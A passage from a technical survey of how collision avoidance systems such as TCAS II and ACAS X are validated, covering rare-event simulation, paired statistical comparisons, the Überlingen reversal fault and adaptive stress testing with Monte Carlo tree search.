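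The same idea works in several stages. In *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, Thipphavong of NASA studied a proposed ground system that would keep aircraft apart automatically, with TCAS and the pilots' eyesight as the last defences. Ten billion plain trials took 15.7 hours and produced 262 NMACs. Thipphavong then split each chain of failures into steps. In one chain, the ground system can't locate at least one of the aircraft, and then TCAS and the pilots fail as well. A small simulation estimated how often the first step happens and saved those cases. A second simulation started from the saved cases and estimated how often the last defences failed. Multiplying the two probabilities gave the risk from that chain.

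Nine such small simulations covered every chain and took 39 minutes. They gave a risk of 2.9 NMACs per hundred million trials, compared with 2.6 from the plain method. The difference could be due to chance, since an estimate from 262 events has an error of about 6 per cent and the faster estimate also has an error. The chain described above accounted for more than 90 per cent of the total.

### Drawing dangerous encounters more often

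Importance sampling goes further by drawing dangerous encounters more often than they really occur and correcting for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of encounter x in the encounter model, and q(x) its probability under the altered sampling. Each encounter then gets a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

The estimated probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) is the sum of the weights of all encounters that ended in an NMAC, divided by N, the number of simulated encounters. An encounter that the computer draws ten times too often has a weight of one tenth.

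Espindle and colleagues first simulated a million ordinary encounters with TCAS on one aircraft. The great majority of those that ended in an NMAC already had small miss distances in the original flight paths. For the main study, they therefore chose a sample in which 95 per cent of encounters had a horizontal miss distance under 500 feet and 47.5 per cent had a vertical one under 100 feet. About 45 per cent of the sample was on course for an NMAC, compared with 0.3 per cent in the model, so the encounters on course for an NMAC had an average weight of about 0.007. The weighted estimate settled at the same value as the unweighted one, 0.0030, with a fraction of the samples. The weighted sample also exposed TCAS to far more difficult situations.

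The method can go wrong if failures occur in encounters that the altered sampling rarely draws. In this study, only 0.1 per cent of the draws had a vertical miss distance above 900 feet. Suppose 2 per cent of the model's encounters pass that far apart vertically but within 500 feet horizontally. A sample of 500,000 would include about 475 of them, with an average weight of 21. If TCAS turned just one of these into an NMAC, the estimated probability would rise by 0.00004, nearly as much as the whole NMAC probability with TCAS on both aircraft, which is about 0.00005. The sample can therefore miss a rare induced collision altogether, or include one that raises the estimate sharply.

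Choosing q by hand takes skill. In theory, the best q draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, and a single sample would give the exact answer. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) describes this as an estimate with zero variance. But sampling from this ideal distribution requires already knowing where the failures are, so *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) approximates it step by step.

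The cross-entropy method makes that approximation. It starts with a family of distributions q(x; θ), such as bell curves whose centre can move, and looks for the setting θ that brings the family closest to the ideal distribution q*:

θ* = argmin D(q* ‖ q(·; θ))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In each round, the computer draws samples, keeps those that came closest to failure, and fits the distribution to them. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) calls the kept samples "elite", their common name. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) lists aircraft collision avoidance among the method's applications.

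In a simple invented example, one number x describes how abruptly an intruder manoeuvres. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an NMAC happens whenever x exceeds 4, so the true probability of an NMAC is about 1 in 32,000. Each round of sampling keeps the tenth of the samples with the highest x, weights them back to the original bell curve, and moves the centre of the sampling curve to their weighted average.

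| Round | Centre of sampling | Top tenth starts at | New centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.04 | 3.32 |
| 3 | 3.32 | 4.60, so keep everything above 4 | 4.23 |

After three rounds, about 59 per cent of samples end in an NMAC. About 450 weighted samples then give an error of 10 per cent, which would take 3.2 million plain samples. The three rounds themselves require a few thousand additional samples.

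This method can miss a separate kind of failure. In the example, if values below −4 also caused NMACs, the bell curve would have moved away from them, and the estimate would be about half the true risk with no sign that anything was wrong. Real encounters have many variables, which makes each round harder to compute and separate kinds of failure harder to notice.

### Running two systems on the same encounters

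Regulators usually want to know which of two systems is safer, which is easier to tell if both face the same encounters. Suppose that in a million encounters there are 100 NMACs with an old system and 80 with a new one. If each system faced its own random encounters, the difference of 20 would have a standard error of √(100 + 80), or about 13, and confidence that the new system is better would be about 93 per cent.

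Now suppose both systems had the same encounters and 75 of the NMACs happened with both. Those 75 don't help to choose between them. What remains is 25 NMACs that happened only with the old system and 5 only with the new. If the systems were equally safe, each of these 30 would be as likely to fall on one side as on the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

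z = (25 − 5) / √(25 + 5) = 3.7

The same number of simulations now gives more than 99.9 per cent confidence. EUROCONTROL uses this test for yes-or-no outcomes and a paired t-test for continuous quantities. When fewer than 25 encounters differ, it calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

Analysts can also use a first batch of encounters to estimate the total needed for a given confidence level, because z grows with the square root of the number of encounters. In EUROCONTROL's example, 50,000 encounters give a z of 1.2, or 88.5 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent, z must be 2.326, which takes about (2.326 / 1.2)² × 50,000 = 188,000 encounters.

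NMACs can be too rare for simulations to show a difference between two systems. In 308,458 encounters from an older European model, only two NMACs remained when both aircraft carried TCAS II, and about 1 per cent of the total risk lay above 30,000 feet. EUROCONTROL estimated that showing ACAS Xa was 40 per cent safer at those heights would have taken about 420 million encounters.

EUROCONTROL's confidence figures are a little too high because EUROCONTROL used one-sided tests but chose the side after seeing which system had done better. A false difference can then appear in either direction, so a stated confidence of 95 per cent should be about 90. This matters little for the many results above 99 per cent, but more for the borderline ones.

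### The 2009 study of TCAS II version 7.1

Besides the plain "level off" instruction, version 7.1 brought better rules for reversing an RA. Before the Überlingen collision, and in a near-collision over Japan in 2001, TCAS had failed to reverse an RA that was no longer working. Espindle and colleagues ran 500,000 weighted encounters from the 2008 American model with both versions, and found these risk ratios:

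| Situation | Version 7.0 | Version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft carry TCAS and both pilots respond | 1.61% | 1.59% |
| Both carry TCAS, but one pilot ignores the RA | 9.85% | 9.61% |
| Only one aircraft carries TCAS, and its pilot responds | 12.46% | 12.29% |

The upgrade was clearly an improvement, though the change from 1.61 to 1.59 per cent is small enough to look like noise. The two versions faced the same encounters, so the researchers could separate the NMACs that the upgrade prevented from the ones it caused. When both pilots responded, it prevented 11.8 per billion flight hours and caused 0.67. When one pilot ignored the RA, it prevented 187 and caused 6.3, a ratio of about 30 to 1. With an unequipped intruder, the ratio was about 66 to 1. (The study's text gives these last two ratios as 3.7 and 8, which doesn't fit the rates in its table.)

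Pilot behaviour affected the risk much more than the software did. When one pilot ignored the RA, the risk ratio for version 7.1 rose sixfold. Unresolved risk rose from 1.28 to 5.34 per cent and induced risk from 0.31 to 4.27 per cent. Induced risk grows the most because the pilot who follows the RA may move into the path of the one who ignores it.

An intruder without TCAS was more dangerous than one whose pilot ignored it. One likely reason is that, in this study, aircraft with TCAS reported their altitude in steps of 25 feet and unequipped ones in steps of 100, so TCAS had less precise altitude data on the unequipped intruder. The 12.29 per cent is more than twice the 5.5 per cent that Kochenderfer and colleagues found in 2010 for the same version against unequipped intruders, with altimeter errors included. Different assumptions about altitude reports and their errors may also explain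 that gap.

The 2009 risk ratios for TCAS version 7.0 are still cited. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues write that TCAS reduces the risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft is equipped and about 62 when both are equipped and responding. These factors match the 2009 ratios, which are based on traffic recorded in 2007 and 2008.

### ACAS Xa against TCAS II in European traffic

EUROCONTROL's 2022 study is the most detailed public comparison of ACAS Xa with TCAS II. To assess safety, it ran nine million synthetic encounters with different equipment, sensor assumptions and pilot behaviour, for a total of about 140 million simulations over three months on cloud computers. In 6.6 million of the encounters, both aircraft were equipped and flying between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, because NMACs there were so rare that a smaller sample could not have distinguished the two systems. EUROCONTROL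 then weighted the results to match that layer's real share of traffic.

Without any collision avoidance system, the scaled set contained 3,835 NMACs. With pilots responding in the standard way and no sensor noise, the risk ratios were:

| Situation | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa, intruder without ADS-B | ACAS Xa, intruder with ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters | 4.9% | 4.2% | 3.7% |
| Both equipped, all altitudes | under 0.2% | under 0.2% | under 0.2% |
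| Both equipped, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.46% | 0.40% |

Overall, ACAS Xa reduced the remaining risk by 16 per cent against intruders without ADS-B and by 24 per cent against intruders with it. The 16 per cent reduction amounts to about 30 fewer NMACs, from roughly 188 to 158. With two independent samples of that size, confidence that the reduction was real would be only about 95 per cent, but EUROCONTROL could report more than 99 per cent because both systems were tested on the same encounters.

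Most of the gain came from a 17 to 27 per cent fall in unresolved NMACs. Induced NMACs fell by about 19 per cent against intruders with ADS-B but did not change significantly against other intruders. Among the altitude layers, the improvement was significant only in the lowest, below 5,000 feet.

Almost all of it also came from encounters with unequipped intruders. Pairs in which both aircraft carried a system accounted for about 2,280 of the original NMACs, and only about four of those remained with either system. That leaves about 1,555 with an unequipped intruder. TCAS II failed in about 12 per cent of that number and ACAS Xa in 9 to 10 per cent. The overall 4.9 per cent therefore averages two very different situations and would change if more small aircraft carried a system, even if the logic stayed the same.

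ACAS Xa had a larger advantage when one pilot ignored the RA. In such encounters between two equipped aircraft, the risk ratio was 3.9 per cent with TCAS II and 2.1 per cent with ACAS Xa, a reduction of up to 47 per cent. EUROCONTROL also ran 100,000 encounters modelled on Überlingen, in which two aircraft climb or descend together and one pilot doesn't follow the RA. ACAS Xa cut the risk in those encounters by about 70 per cent, in line with American tests that had found it more than three times as safe as TCAS II.

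To compare alert rates, EUROCONTROL used real encounters from its 12 million hours of radar data, selecting those that triggered an RA in simulation with at least one of the systems. TCAS II issued 1,624 RAs in these encounters and ACAS Xa issued 638, about 60 per cent fewer. The reduction was 86 per cent when one aircraft was levelling off 1,000 feet above or below another in level flight. ACAS Xa also strengthened its first RA much less often than TCAS II.

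ACAS Xa performed worse than TCAS II in a few respects. Against unequipped intruders, it issued 104 RAs with either no prior traffic advisory or one less than five seconds earlier, compared with 71 for TCAS II. It issued six RAs, instead of one, to aircraft levelling off at the gentle rate recommended by ICAO. More of the very close encounters also produced no RA.

### The layer where ACAS Xa did worse

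Between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa was less safe than TCAS II when both aircraft carried a system and both pilots responded. The remaining risk was 12 per cent higher against intruders with ADS-B and 30 per cent higher against those without. Confidence in this result exceeds 99 per cent. Risk was also higher when one aircraft carried ACAS Xa and the other TCAS II. Unresolved risk hardly differed, so the system had induced the extra NMACs.

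Sensor noise widened the gap. When EUROCONTROL added the largest errors that the standard allows and included unequipped intruders, ACAS Xa had 39 per cent more risk in this layer against aircraft without ADS-B, with a stated confidence of 94 per cent. Real sensors may be more accurate than the standard requires.

EUROCONTROL found a common pattern in the worst cases. Two aircraft were climbing or descending in the same direction, one chasing the other vertically, and ACAS Xa told the ownship to level off, which would make the two cross in altitude. In an invented example of how this can fail, the ownship is at 8,300 feet, climbing at 1,000 feet per minute. An unequipped intruder is at 6,500 feet, climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, and the two will be closest in 25 seconds.

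| What happens | Ownship | Intruder | Vertical separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RA, intruder keeps climbing | 8,720 ft | 9,000 ft | 280 ft |
| "Level off", intruder keeps climbing | 8,400 ft | 9,000 ft | 600 ft |
| "Level off", intruder levels off at 8,450 ft | 8,400 ft | 8,450 ft | 50 ft |
| No RA, intruder levels off at 8,450 ft | 8,720 ft | 8,450 ft | 270 ft |

A "Level off" RA more than doubles the separation if the intruder keeps climbing, but if the intruder also levels off, the RA causes an NMAC that would not have happened otherwise. A firmer instruction would be safer. EUROCONTROL explains that an aircraft that has to cross the intruder's altitude should first climb or descend decisively and then level off, so that it finishes crossing well before the two aircraft meet. This leaves a margin for a slow pilot, an error in the tracked altitude or a late change by the intruder.

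With unequipped intruders, the problem appeared mostly when the intruder was climbing or descending faster than 5,000 feet per minute. The 2008 American encounter model contains no such aircraft, so a test with that model could not have found most of these cases. With both aircraft equipped, the problem appeared only when the ACAS Xa aircraft chose the direction first.

The loss is small, at most 0.1 percentage points of risk ratio. EUROCONTROL weighs it against the gain of 1.8 points when one pilot ignores the RA. It calculates that ACAS Xa has the lower overall risk if more than about 1 pilot in 18 fails to follow RAs in these encounters, and says that real non-compliance is higher than that. The argument is reasonable, but the 1.8 points are an average over all altitudes, while the loss occurs in only one altitude layer, so the break-even point for that layer could be different.

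### Where recorded and synthetic encounters disagree

EUROCONTROL measured alerts on both the recorded encounters and a second set of 200,000 synthetic ones. The two sets should produce similar results, so comparing them provides a rare check on an encounter model. The table shows the change from TCAS II to ACAS Xa.

| Measure | Recorded encounters | Synthetic encounters |
|---|---|---|
| All RAs | −60% | −45% |
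| RAs that strengthen an earlier one, unequipped intruder | −66% | −65% |
| Reversals, unequipped intruder | +113% | +37% |
| Deviations above 300 feet | +39% | −24% |
| "Level off" RAs that cross altitudes, unequipped intruder | +400% | −26% |

The first three rows agree on direction, and the second agrees almost exactly. The last two contradict each other. A deviation here is the distance by which an RA takes an aircraft outside the band of altitudes it would have used anyway. Large deviations worry controllers because they can bring the aircraft close to a third one. In the recorded encounters with unequipped intruders there were 71 above 300 feet with TCAS II and 99 with ACAS Xa, with a stated confidence of 99 per cent. The synthetic encounters show a fall with equal confidence. (The size of the fall is also uncertain, since EUROCONTROL gives 24 per cent in one place and 14 to 18 per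 cent in its summary of results.)

Both results are statistically firm, so the disagreement must come from the encounters themselves, and more simulations can't settle it. EUROCONTROL prefers the recorded data in such cases because they leave less room for distortion. It also advises against trusting the synthetic results for deviations above 600 feet.

The row on crossing "level off" RAs is more troubling because these RAs caused the induced NMACs between 5,000 and 13,500 feet. In the recorded encounters, EUROCONTROL found that some of these RAs reduced separation but none induced an NMAC. The safety results, however, come entirely from synthetic encounters. If the safety version of the model also produces too few of the situations that lead to these RAs, the true disadvantage in that layer is larger than the simulations show.

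Replaying recorded encounters also has problems, because the simulator often fails to reproduce the original RA. Espindle and colleagues replayed encounters near Boston in which an aircraft had transmitted an RA telling its pilot to adjust vertical speed. Of 518 such encounters, only 239 produced any RA in the simulator, and about a quarter produced an RA of the same type and timing as the original. Small errors in the smoothed radar tracks probably decided whether TCAS alerted. The researchers expected to match more cases by varying the tracks slightly.

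### Why American and European risk ratios differ

Studies of the same system on the two continents have produced very different numbers. The table lists the main ones, all with standard pilot responses unless otherwise noted. The figure for unequipped intruders in the last row comes from the subtraction above.

| Encounter model | TCAS II version | Both respond | One ignores the RA | Unequipped intruder |
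|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1990s | 7.0 | 2.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| Europe, early 2000s | 7.0 | 2.0% | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| United States, 2008 | 7.1 | 1.59% | 9.61% | 12.29% |
| Europe, 2022 | 7.1 | under 0.2% | 3.9% | about 12% |

Espindle and colleagues pointed to vertical manoeuvres to explain why the early European figures were so much higher than their own. A climbing or descending intruder is harder for TCAS to track, and 60 to 75 per cent of aircraft in the American encounters were in level flight, compared with 35 to 55 per cent in the European ones. In their simulations with version 7.0, the risk ratio was 10.8 per cent against level intruders and 16.1 per cent against the others.

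This can explain only a small part of the gap. Even with only 35 per cent of intruders in level flight, those two figures average 14.2 per cent, far below 23.1. The manoeuvres in the European model must also have been harder to handle, or some other difference contributed. That model allowed each aircraft only one manoeuvre per encounter, and its data came from southern England and France and included a larger share of traffic near airports.

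By 2022 the European ratio for unequipped intruders was close to the American one, but the ratio for two equipped aircraft was about eight times lower. None of these studies ran both models through the same simulator with the same settings, so the cause of the difference is uncertain. Altimeter errors are one possible cause. EUROCONTROL describes its figure as the risk from the logic, and it took its altimeter settings from work on ACAS Xu. When a system fails in only a few cases in a thousand, such settings can largely determine the result.

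Induced risk is even harder to compare, because the studies define it differently. EUROCONTROL accounts for altimeter error after each simulation by calculating the chance that the true vertical separation was below 100 feet. In its report's example, each aircraft's altimeter error follows a double-exponential distribution with a scale of 72 feet. Two aircraft whose altimeters show them 60 feet apart then have a 52 per cent chance of a true NMAC. At 330 feet the chance is about 5 per cent.

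Suppose an RA increases the indicated vertical separation between two aircraft from 60 to 330 feet. This cuts the risk by nine-tenths, but the remaining 5 per cent is, strictly speaking, all induced, because an altimeter error large enough to cause an NMAC at 330 feet would have kept the aircraft safely apart at 60. EUROCONTROL's method, adopted from an earlier British study, counts such risk as unresolved unless the RA made the aircraft cross in altitude. Espindle and colleagues count any NMAC that happens only with TCAS as induced.

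An airspace with a lower risk ratio can still have more NMACs per flight hour if aircraft meet more often. The American encounter rate in 2008 was seven times the earlier European one, partly because of denser traffic and more flying under visual rules. The chance of an NMAC in each encounter without TCAS was about the same, at 0.0030 and 0.0028. With both aircraft equipped and responding, the NMAC rate works out at about eight per ten million flight hours in the United States and a little over one in Europe, although the American risk ratio was lower. The rate for airliners was lower because they spend little time at low altitude outside the controlled airspace around airports, where most American encounters took place.

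EUROCONTROL has also estimated the effect of TCAS II in practice, using observed NMACs, hours flown and earlier studies. It expects a mid-air collision in Europe about every ten years with TCAS II and every three years without it, a reduction of about 70 per cent. The simulated risk ratio of 4.9 per cent would mean a reduction of about 95 per cent, but it assumes that the equipment works and that pilots follow every RA promptly.

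## Searching for encounters in which the system fails

Engineers use random encounters to measure how often a system fails. To fix the system, they also need to see how it fails, which takes a long time with random encounters because nearly all of them end safely. Engineers therefore build difficult encounters by hand or have a computer search for them.

A random sample of encounters has to resemble real traffic, or its risk ratio means little, whereas a stress test needs encounters that are likely to cause trouble. Chludzinski's *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (2009) describes tests in which aircraft manoeuvred at the worst moment for TCAS, including some encounters that nobody would expect a collision avoidance system to resolve. The share of encounters that end in an NMAC depends on how hard the designers made the test, so it can't be used to estimate risk.

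### Überlingen and the missing reversal

On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154, both carrying TCAS II version 7.0, were flying level at about 36,000 feet on converging tracks near Überlingen. Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event | Seconds to collision |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | 43 |
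| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend | 36 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev | 29 |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster | 22 |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent to the controller | 13 |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster | 8 |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | 0 |

Both aircraft descended because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. A reversal would have had the Boeing climb and the Tupolev keep descending, but neither aircraft received one. Version 7.0 had introduced reversals between two TCAS aircraft largely for cases like this, in which one pilot doesn't follow the RA. Chabert concludes that TCAS worked as specified, but that the reversal rules failed to achieve their purpose.

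A EUROCONTROL monitoring project had identified the fault, labelled SA01, in early 2000 and proposed a correction the same year. Real cases then occurred in Japan, Belgium, France and Germany before the collision. In the Belgian case, in July 2001, one aircraft was level at 28,000 feet when another climbed past 27,000 feet, where it should have levelled off. TCAS issued a climb instruction to the second aircraft and a descend instruction to the first, but both descended and passed with 108 feet of vertical separation. When Chabert's team replayed the radar tracks with version 7.0, the reversal came one second before closest approach.

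SA01 covers three related faults. In SA01a, both aircraft carry TCAS and a necessary reversal comes late or never. SA01b is the same failure against an intruder without a working TCAS. SA01c is a harmful reversal while both pilots are following their RAs. In one of Chabert's theoretical examples of SA01c, an aircraft climbs too far, and its pilot notices and starts to level off just as TCAS issues an RA to keep climbing through the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS detects the levelling-off and reverses the RA just as the pilot begins to comply with the original one. The reversal leads to an NMAC, whereas following the first RA would have left more than 400 feet between the aircraft.

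### Why version 7.0 kept the wrong advice

Three rules in version 7.0 could prevent a reversal, and all three apply in this invented example. Aircraft A has a "climb" RA, but its pilot is following a controller's instructions and descending at 1,800 feet per minute. Aircraft B has a "descend" RA and is obeying it at the same rate. Twenty seconds before the aircraft pass, A is at 35,700 feet and B is at 35,650, so they will pass 50 feet apart vertically if nothing changes.

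Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address could start a reversal. Suppose this is B. Version 7.0 allowed B to change from "descend" to "climb" only if B was at least 100 feet above A. But B is 50 feet below A, and will stay there until they meet because both aircraft are descending at the same rate.

If A has the lower address instead, another problem arises. Before reversing, TCAS calculated how much separation the present RA would achieve, and it always assumed that its own pilot was obeying. On that assumption A would soon be climbing at 1,500 feet per minute and would clear B by about 960 feet, so there would be no reason to reverse. (The 100-foot rule would block A as well, because A would have to be 100 feet below B before switching to "descend".)

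The correction proposed in 2000, CP112, could detect an aircraft moving against its own RA. But it helped only when that aircraft also had the lower address, about half of all cases. Removing the priority rule would have been a major change and might have caused problems with the older versions that other aircraft still carried. Chabert's team therefore looked for something that both aircraft could measure. In the real SA01a events, the predicted vertical distance at closest approach was small when calculated from either aircraft, whichever pilot was disobeying.

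The enhanced version, CP112E, uses that prediction. In the example, TCAS on B projects both descents forward, predicts a vertical separation of 50 feet, and reverses after several such results, so that one bad reading can't trigger a reversal. CP112E also relaxes the 100-foot rule, so that B may climb back through A's altitude if the two are already very close vertically. If B's pilot responds to the reversal in the standard way, B ends up about 780 feet above A. If A has priority, TCAS on A detects that its pilot is going the wrong way and projects the actual descent, whereas version 7.0 would have assumed a climb.

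Chabert tested the change on two encounter models and reported these risk ratios:

| Situation | ICAO model, 7.0 | With CP112E | European model, 7.0 | With CP112E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pilots obey | 1.1% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| One pilot ignores the RA | 11.0% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 16.8% |
| Intruder without TCAS | 9.9% | 9.3% | 12.7% | 12.5% |

When one pilot ignores the RA, CP112E removes 36 per cent of the remaining risk in ICAO's model but only 12 per cent in the European one. The ICAO model describes an idealised airspace and tests the reversal rules more severely. The European model comes from French and British radar data, so 12 per cent is probably the better estimate of what the change would have achieved in European traffic at the time. Chabert's team also ran CP112E on four of the real events, including Überlingen, and found that it improved the reversals. They found no harmful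 side effects in more than 1,000 recorded encounters and reported that the safety gain involved no trade-off.

### Sweeping through 8.4 million encounters

A larger stress test did show a trade-off. The FAA's Fast-Time Encounter Generator simulated about 8.4 million encounters, varying quantities such as vertical speed, acceleration and planned vertical separation over somewhat wider ranges than in normal traffic. Chludzinski's team at Lincoln Laboratory then looked for encounters that ended differently with versions 7.0 and 7.1, the latter of which contains CP112E and the plain "level off" instruction.

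| Situation | NMACs that 7.1 prevented | NMACs that 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot ignores the RA | 648 | 40 |
| Intruder without TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

The team grouped the changed outcomes by encounter type, starting vertical rates and sequence of RAs, and studied one encounter from each group in detail. For the 648 prevented NMACs, this left 30 cases to study. The new "level off" instruction accounted for some of the changes in the first two rows, preventing an NMAC in 60 encounters and leading to one in 17. In some of those 17, its only effect was to shift a later RA by one second.

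Most of the 23 new NMACs in which the pilots obeyed TCAS began with an aircraft climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute, which TCAS told to go the other way. The aircraft needs time to change direction, and the tracking software lags behind it. So for a few seconds both aircraft seem to be moving the same way, as at Überlingen, and CP112E orders an unnecessary reversal. In 21 of the 23, both aircraft reported their altitude only in 100-foot steps, a rare combination with version 7.1. Chludzinski judged these cases undesirable but not alarming.

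With obedient pilots, version 7.1 prevented nearly 18 times as many NMACs as it caused in the encounters that Espindle and colleagues drew at random from the American model, but in the stress test version 7.1 caused 23 and prevented none. The results are compatible because the stress test sampled awkward situations without regard to how often they occur. The stress test revealed a new weakness in version 7.1, but only the random encounters could show that the weakness was small compared with the benefit.

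The part of CP112E meant to fix SA01c had a worse side effect. In early tests, it reduced separation in some encounters where both pilots obeyed. The designers withdrew that part because SA01c had appeared only in simulations and they didn't want to delay the fix for SA01a, which had appeared in real flights. Chludzinski's report came out in April 2009, nearly seven years after the collision.

Developers later used a set of 100,000 encounters named SA01 to compare version 7.1 with ACAS Xa. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) reports that 4.1 per cent ended in an NMAC with version 7.1 and 1.9 per cent with a prototype of ACAS Xa, a reduction of 54 per cent. With a later version of the logic, EUROCONTROL found a reduction of about 70 per cent in its Überlingen-like encounters. Both results are based on failure rates in encounters that developers assembled because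 they are hard, so they do not continue the series in Chabert's table, which gives risk ratios over all traffic in a model.

The number of encounters in a parameter sweep grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million encounters, and ten values for each of twelve make a trillion. If two pilots can each change speed, climb rate and turn rate every second, a 50-second encounter involves 300 separate choices. A sweep can therefore cover only a few simple manoeuvres, and the designer has to guess in advance which ones matter.

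### Adaptive stress testing

In adaptive stress testing (AST), a program chooses the pilots' manoeuvres at each second of an encounter to try to cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC), and learns from the results. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, introduced the method in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X.

AST looks for the most likely path to an NMAC. An intruder that dives at the last moment can cause an NMAC with almost any aircraft, so designers would learn little from such an encounter. The encounter model gives each choice x a probability p(x | s), which depends on the current state s. AST tries to maximize the product of these probabilities among paths that end in an NMAC.

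This is a Markov decision process again, the framework behind the ACAS X logic table. The state is the state of the whole simulator, including both aircraft and their collision avoidance systems. The actions are the disturbances, meaning anything in the simulation that would normally be random. In these studies they are the pilots' intended changes of speed, climb and turn. The 2020 version of the reward is:

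- ln p(x | s) for each step along the way;
- R, a fixed number that is zero or more, if the path ends in an NMAC;
- −d if it ends without one, where d is the smallest distance between the aircraft.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the path with the highest sum also has the highest product. Here is an invented encounter of three steps, with R set to 0 and distances in feet.

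| What the intruder does | Probabilities | Sum of logarithms | Outcome | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight on | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.3 | Misses by 900 ft | −900.3 |
| Begins a gentle descent | 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 | −2.4 | Misses by 300 ft | −302.4 |
| Dives sharply | 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 | −12.2 | NMAC | −12.2 |
| Descends, then levels off | 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | −4.6 | NMAC | −4.6 |

The last path scores highest, with a probability of 0.01, 2,000 times that of the dive. The first two rows show why the miss distance matters. In the original formula, every path without an NMAC scored minus infinity, so a miss by 300 feet scored the same as a miss by 900, and the program had almost nothing to guide its search until it found a failure by chance. With the miss distance included, it can try variations on the gentle descent and get progressively closer to an NMAC.

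The search needs to go back to earlier moments and try something else, but the FAA had supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal memory the researchers couldn't read or reset. They therefore used random seeds as the search's actions. A seed is a number that starts a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same values. The search picks a seed for each second, and the simulator turns it into a particular set of pilot actions. To return to second 20, the search restarts the encounter and replays the first 20 seeds.

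There are far too many seeds to try them all. The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that had become known for playing the board game Go. It builds a tree whose branches are the seeds tried so far, and each round has four stages:

1. Starting at the first second, the program follows branches that have done well, and sometimes adds a new one.
2. When it comes to a point that isn't in the tree, it adds that point.
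3. It finishes the encounter with random seeds.
4. It adds up the reward and updates the average of every branch it used.

When choosing between existing branches, it takes the one with the highest value of

average reward + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to this point in the tree, n is the number of times the program has tried this branch, and c sets how much it explores. The studies used c = 100. Suppose one branch has an average of −900 after ten tries and another has −950 after two. Their scores are about −850 and −839, so the program picks the second branch, which looks worse but which it has hardly tested.

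A separate rule lets the program add a new branch only while the number of branches is below 0.5 × N^0.85, where N is the number of visits. This allows about 25 branches after 100 visits and 320 after 2,000. Without such a limit, the program would try a new seed every time without testing the old ones further.

### What the searches found in ACAS X

The 2015 study ran a search of 2,000 rounds from each of 100 starting situations in the American encounter model, with ACAS X on both aircraft. Eighteen of these searches found an NMAC. A further 100 searches used three aircraft, spaced evenly around a circle and heading for its centre, and 25 of those found an NMAC. The 2020 paper reports the same experiments, so the two papers contain one set of results.

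Lee and colleagues also compared the method with plain random search on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both the same computing time on a laptop. Tree search found more NMACs the longer it ran, and random search found none. Random search is a weak baseline, though, and the researchers didn't test importance sampling or the cross-entropy method, which also steer towards failures. In 2020 they argued that those methods don't use the way an encounter unfolds step by step. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure how much difference it makes.

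They sorted the failures by hand. In several, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. One aircraft received a "climb" RA while it was still above the other, but by the time its pilot acted it was below, so the climb took it towards the other aircraft. The RA was then reversed, but too late to help. Other failures involved fast turns, which suddenly shorten the time to closest approach, or an aircraft in level flight that accelerated towards the other just as they were about to pass. Most had more than one cause.

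Some failures were due in large part to the simulator. During the five-second delay, a simulated pilot continues with whatever the search has chosen, which was sometimes a hard manoeuvre in exactly the wrong direction. Real pilots seldom do this, and ACAS X resolved most of the encounters in which it happened. The sudden accelerations are also rarer in reality than in the model, because a traffic advisory would normally have warned the pilot, and the simulated pilots ignored traffic advisories.

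The most useful three-aircraft failure was a deadlock. Collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, so an aircraft can receive "do not climb" from one neighbour and "do not descend" from another. Normally this happens to only one of the three, which stays level while the others climb or descend around it. The search found encounters in which all three received contradictory messages. ACAS X then gave them all the same vertical rate, and they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it for both TCAS and ACAS X. Because the search program had no information about how coordination works, its rediscovery of the problem is better evidence for the method than another last-second dive would have been.

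In another of the three-aircraft encounters, one aircraft was caught between a second below it and a third descending from above. Lee and colleagues doubted that any good solution existed. Such a failure doesn't necessarily mean that the system should be changed. ACAS X could prevent some of the sudden-manoeuvre NMACs by alerting earlier whenever two aircraft are due to pass close together, but it would then issue many more unnecessary alerts.

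### Failures of one system that the other avoids

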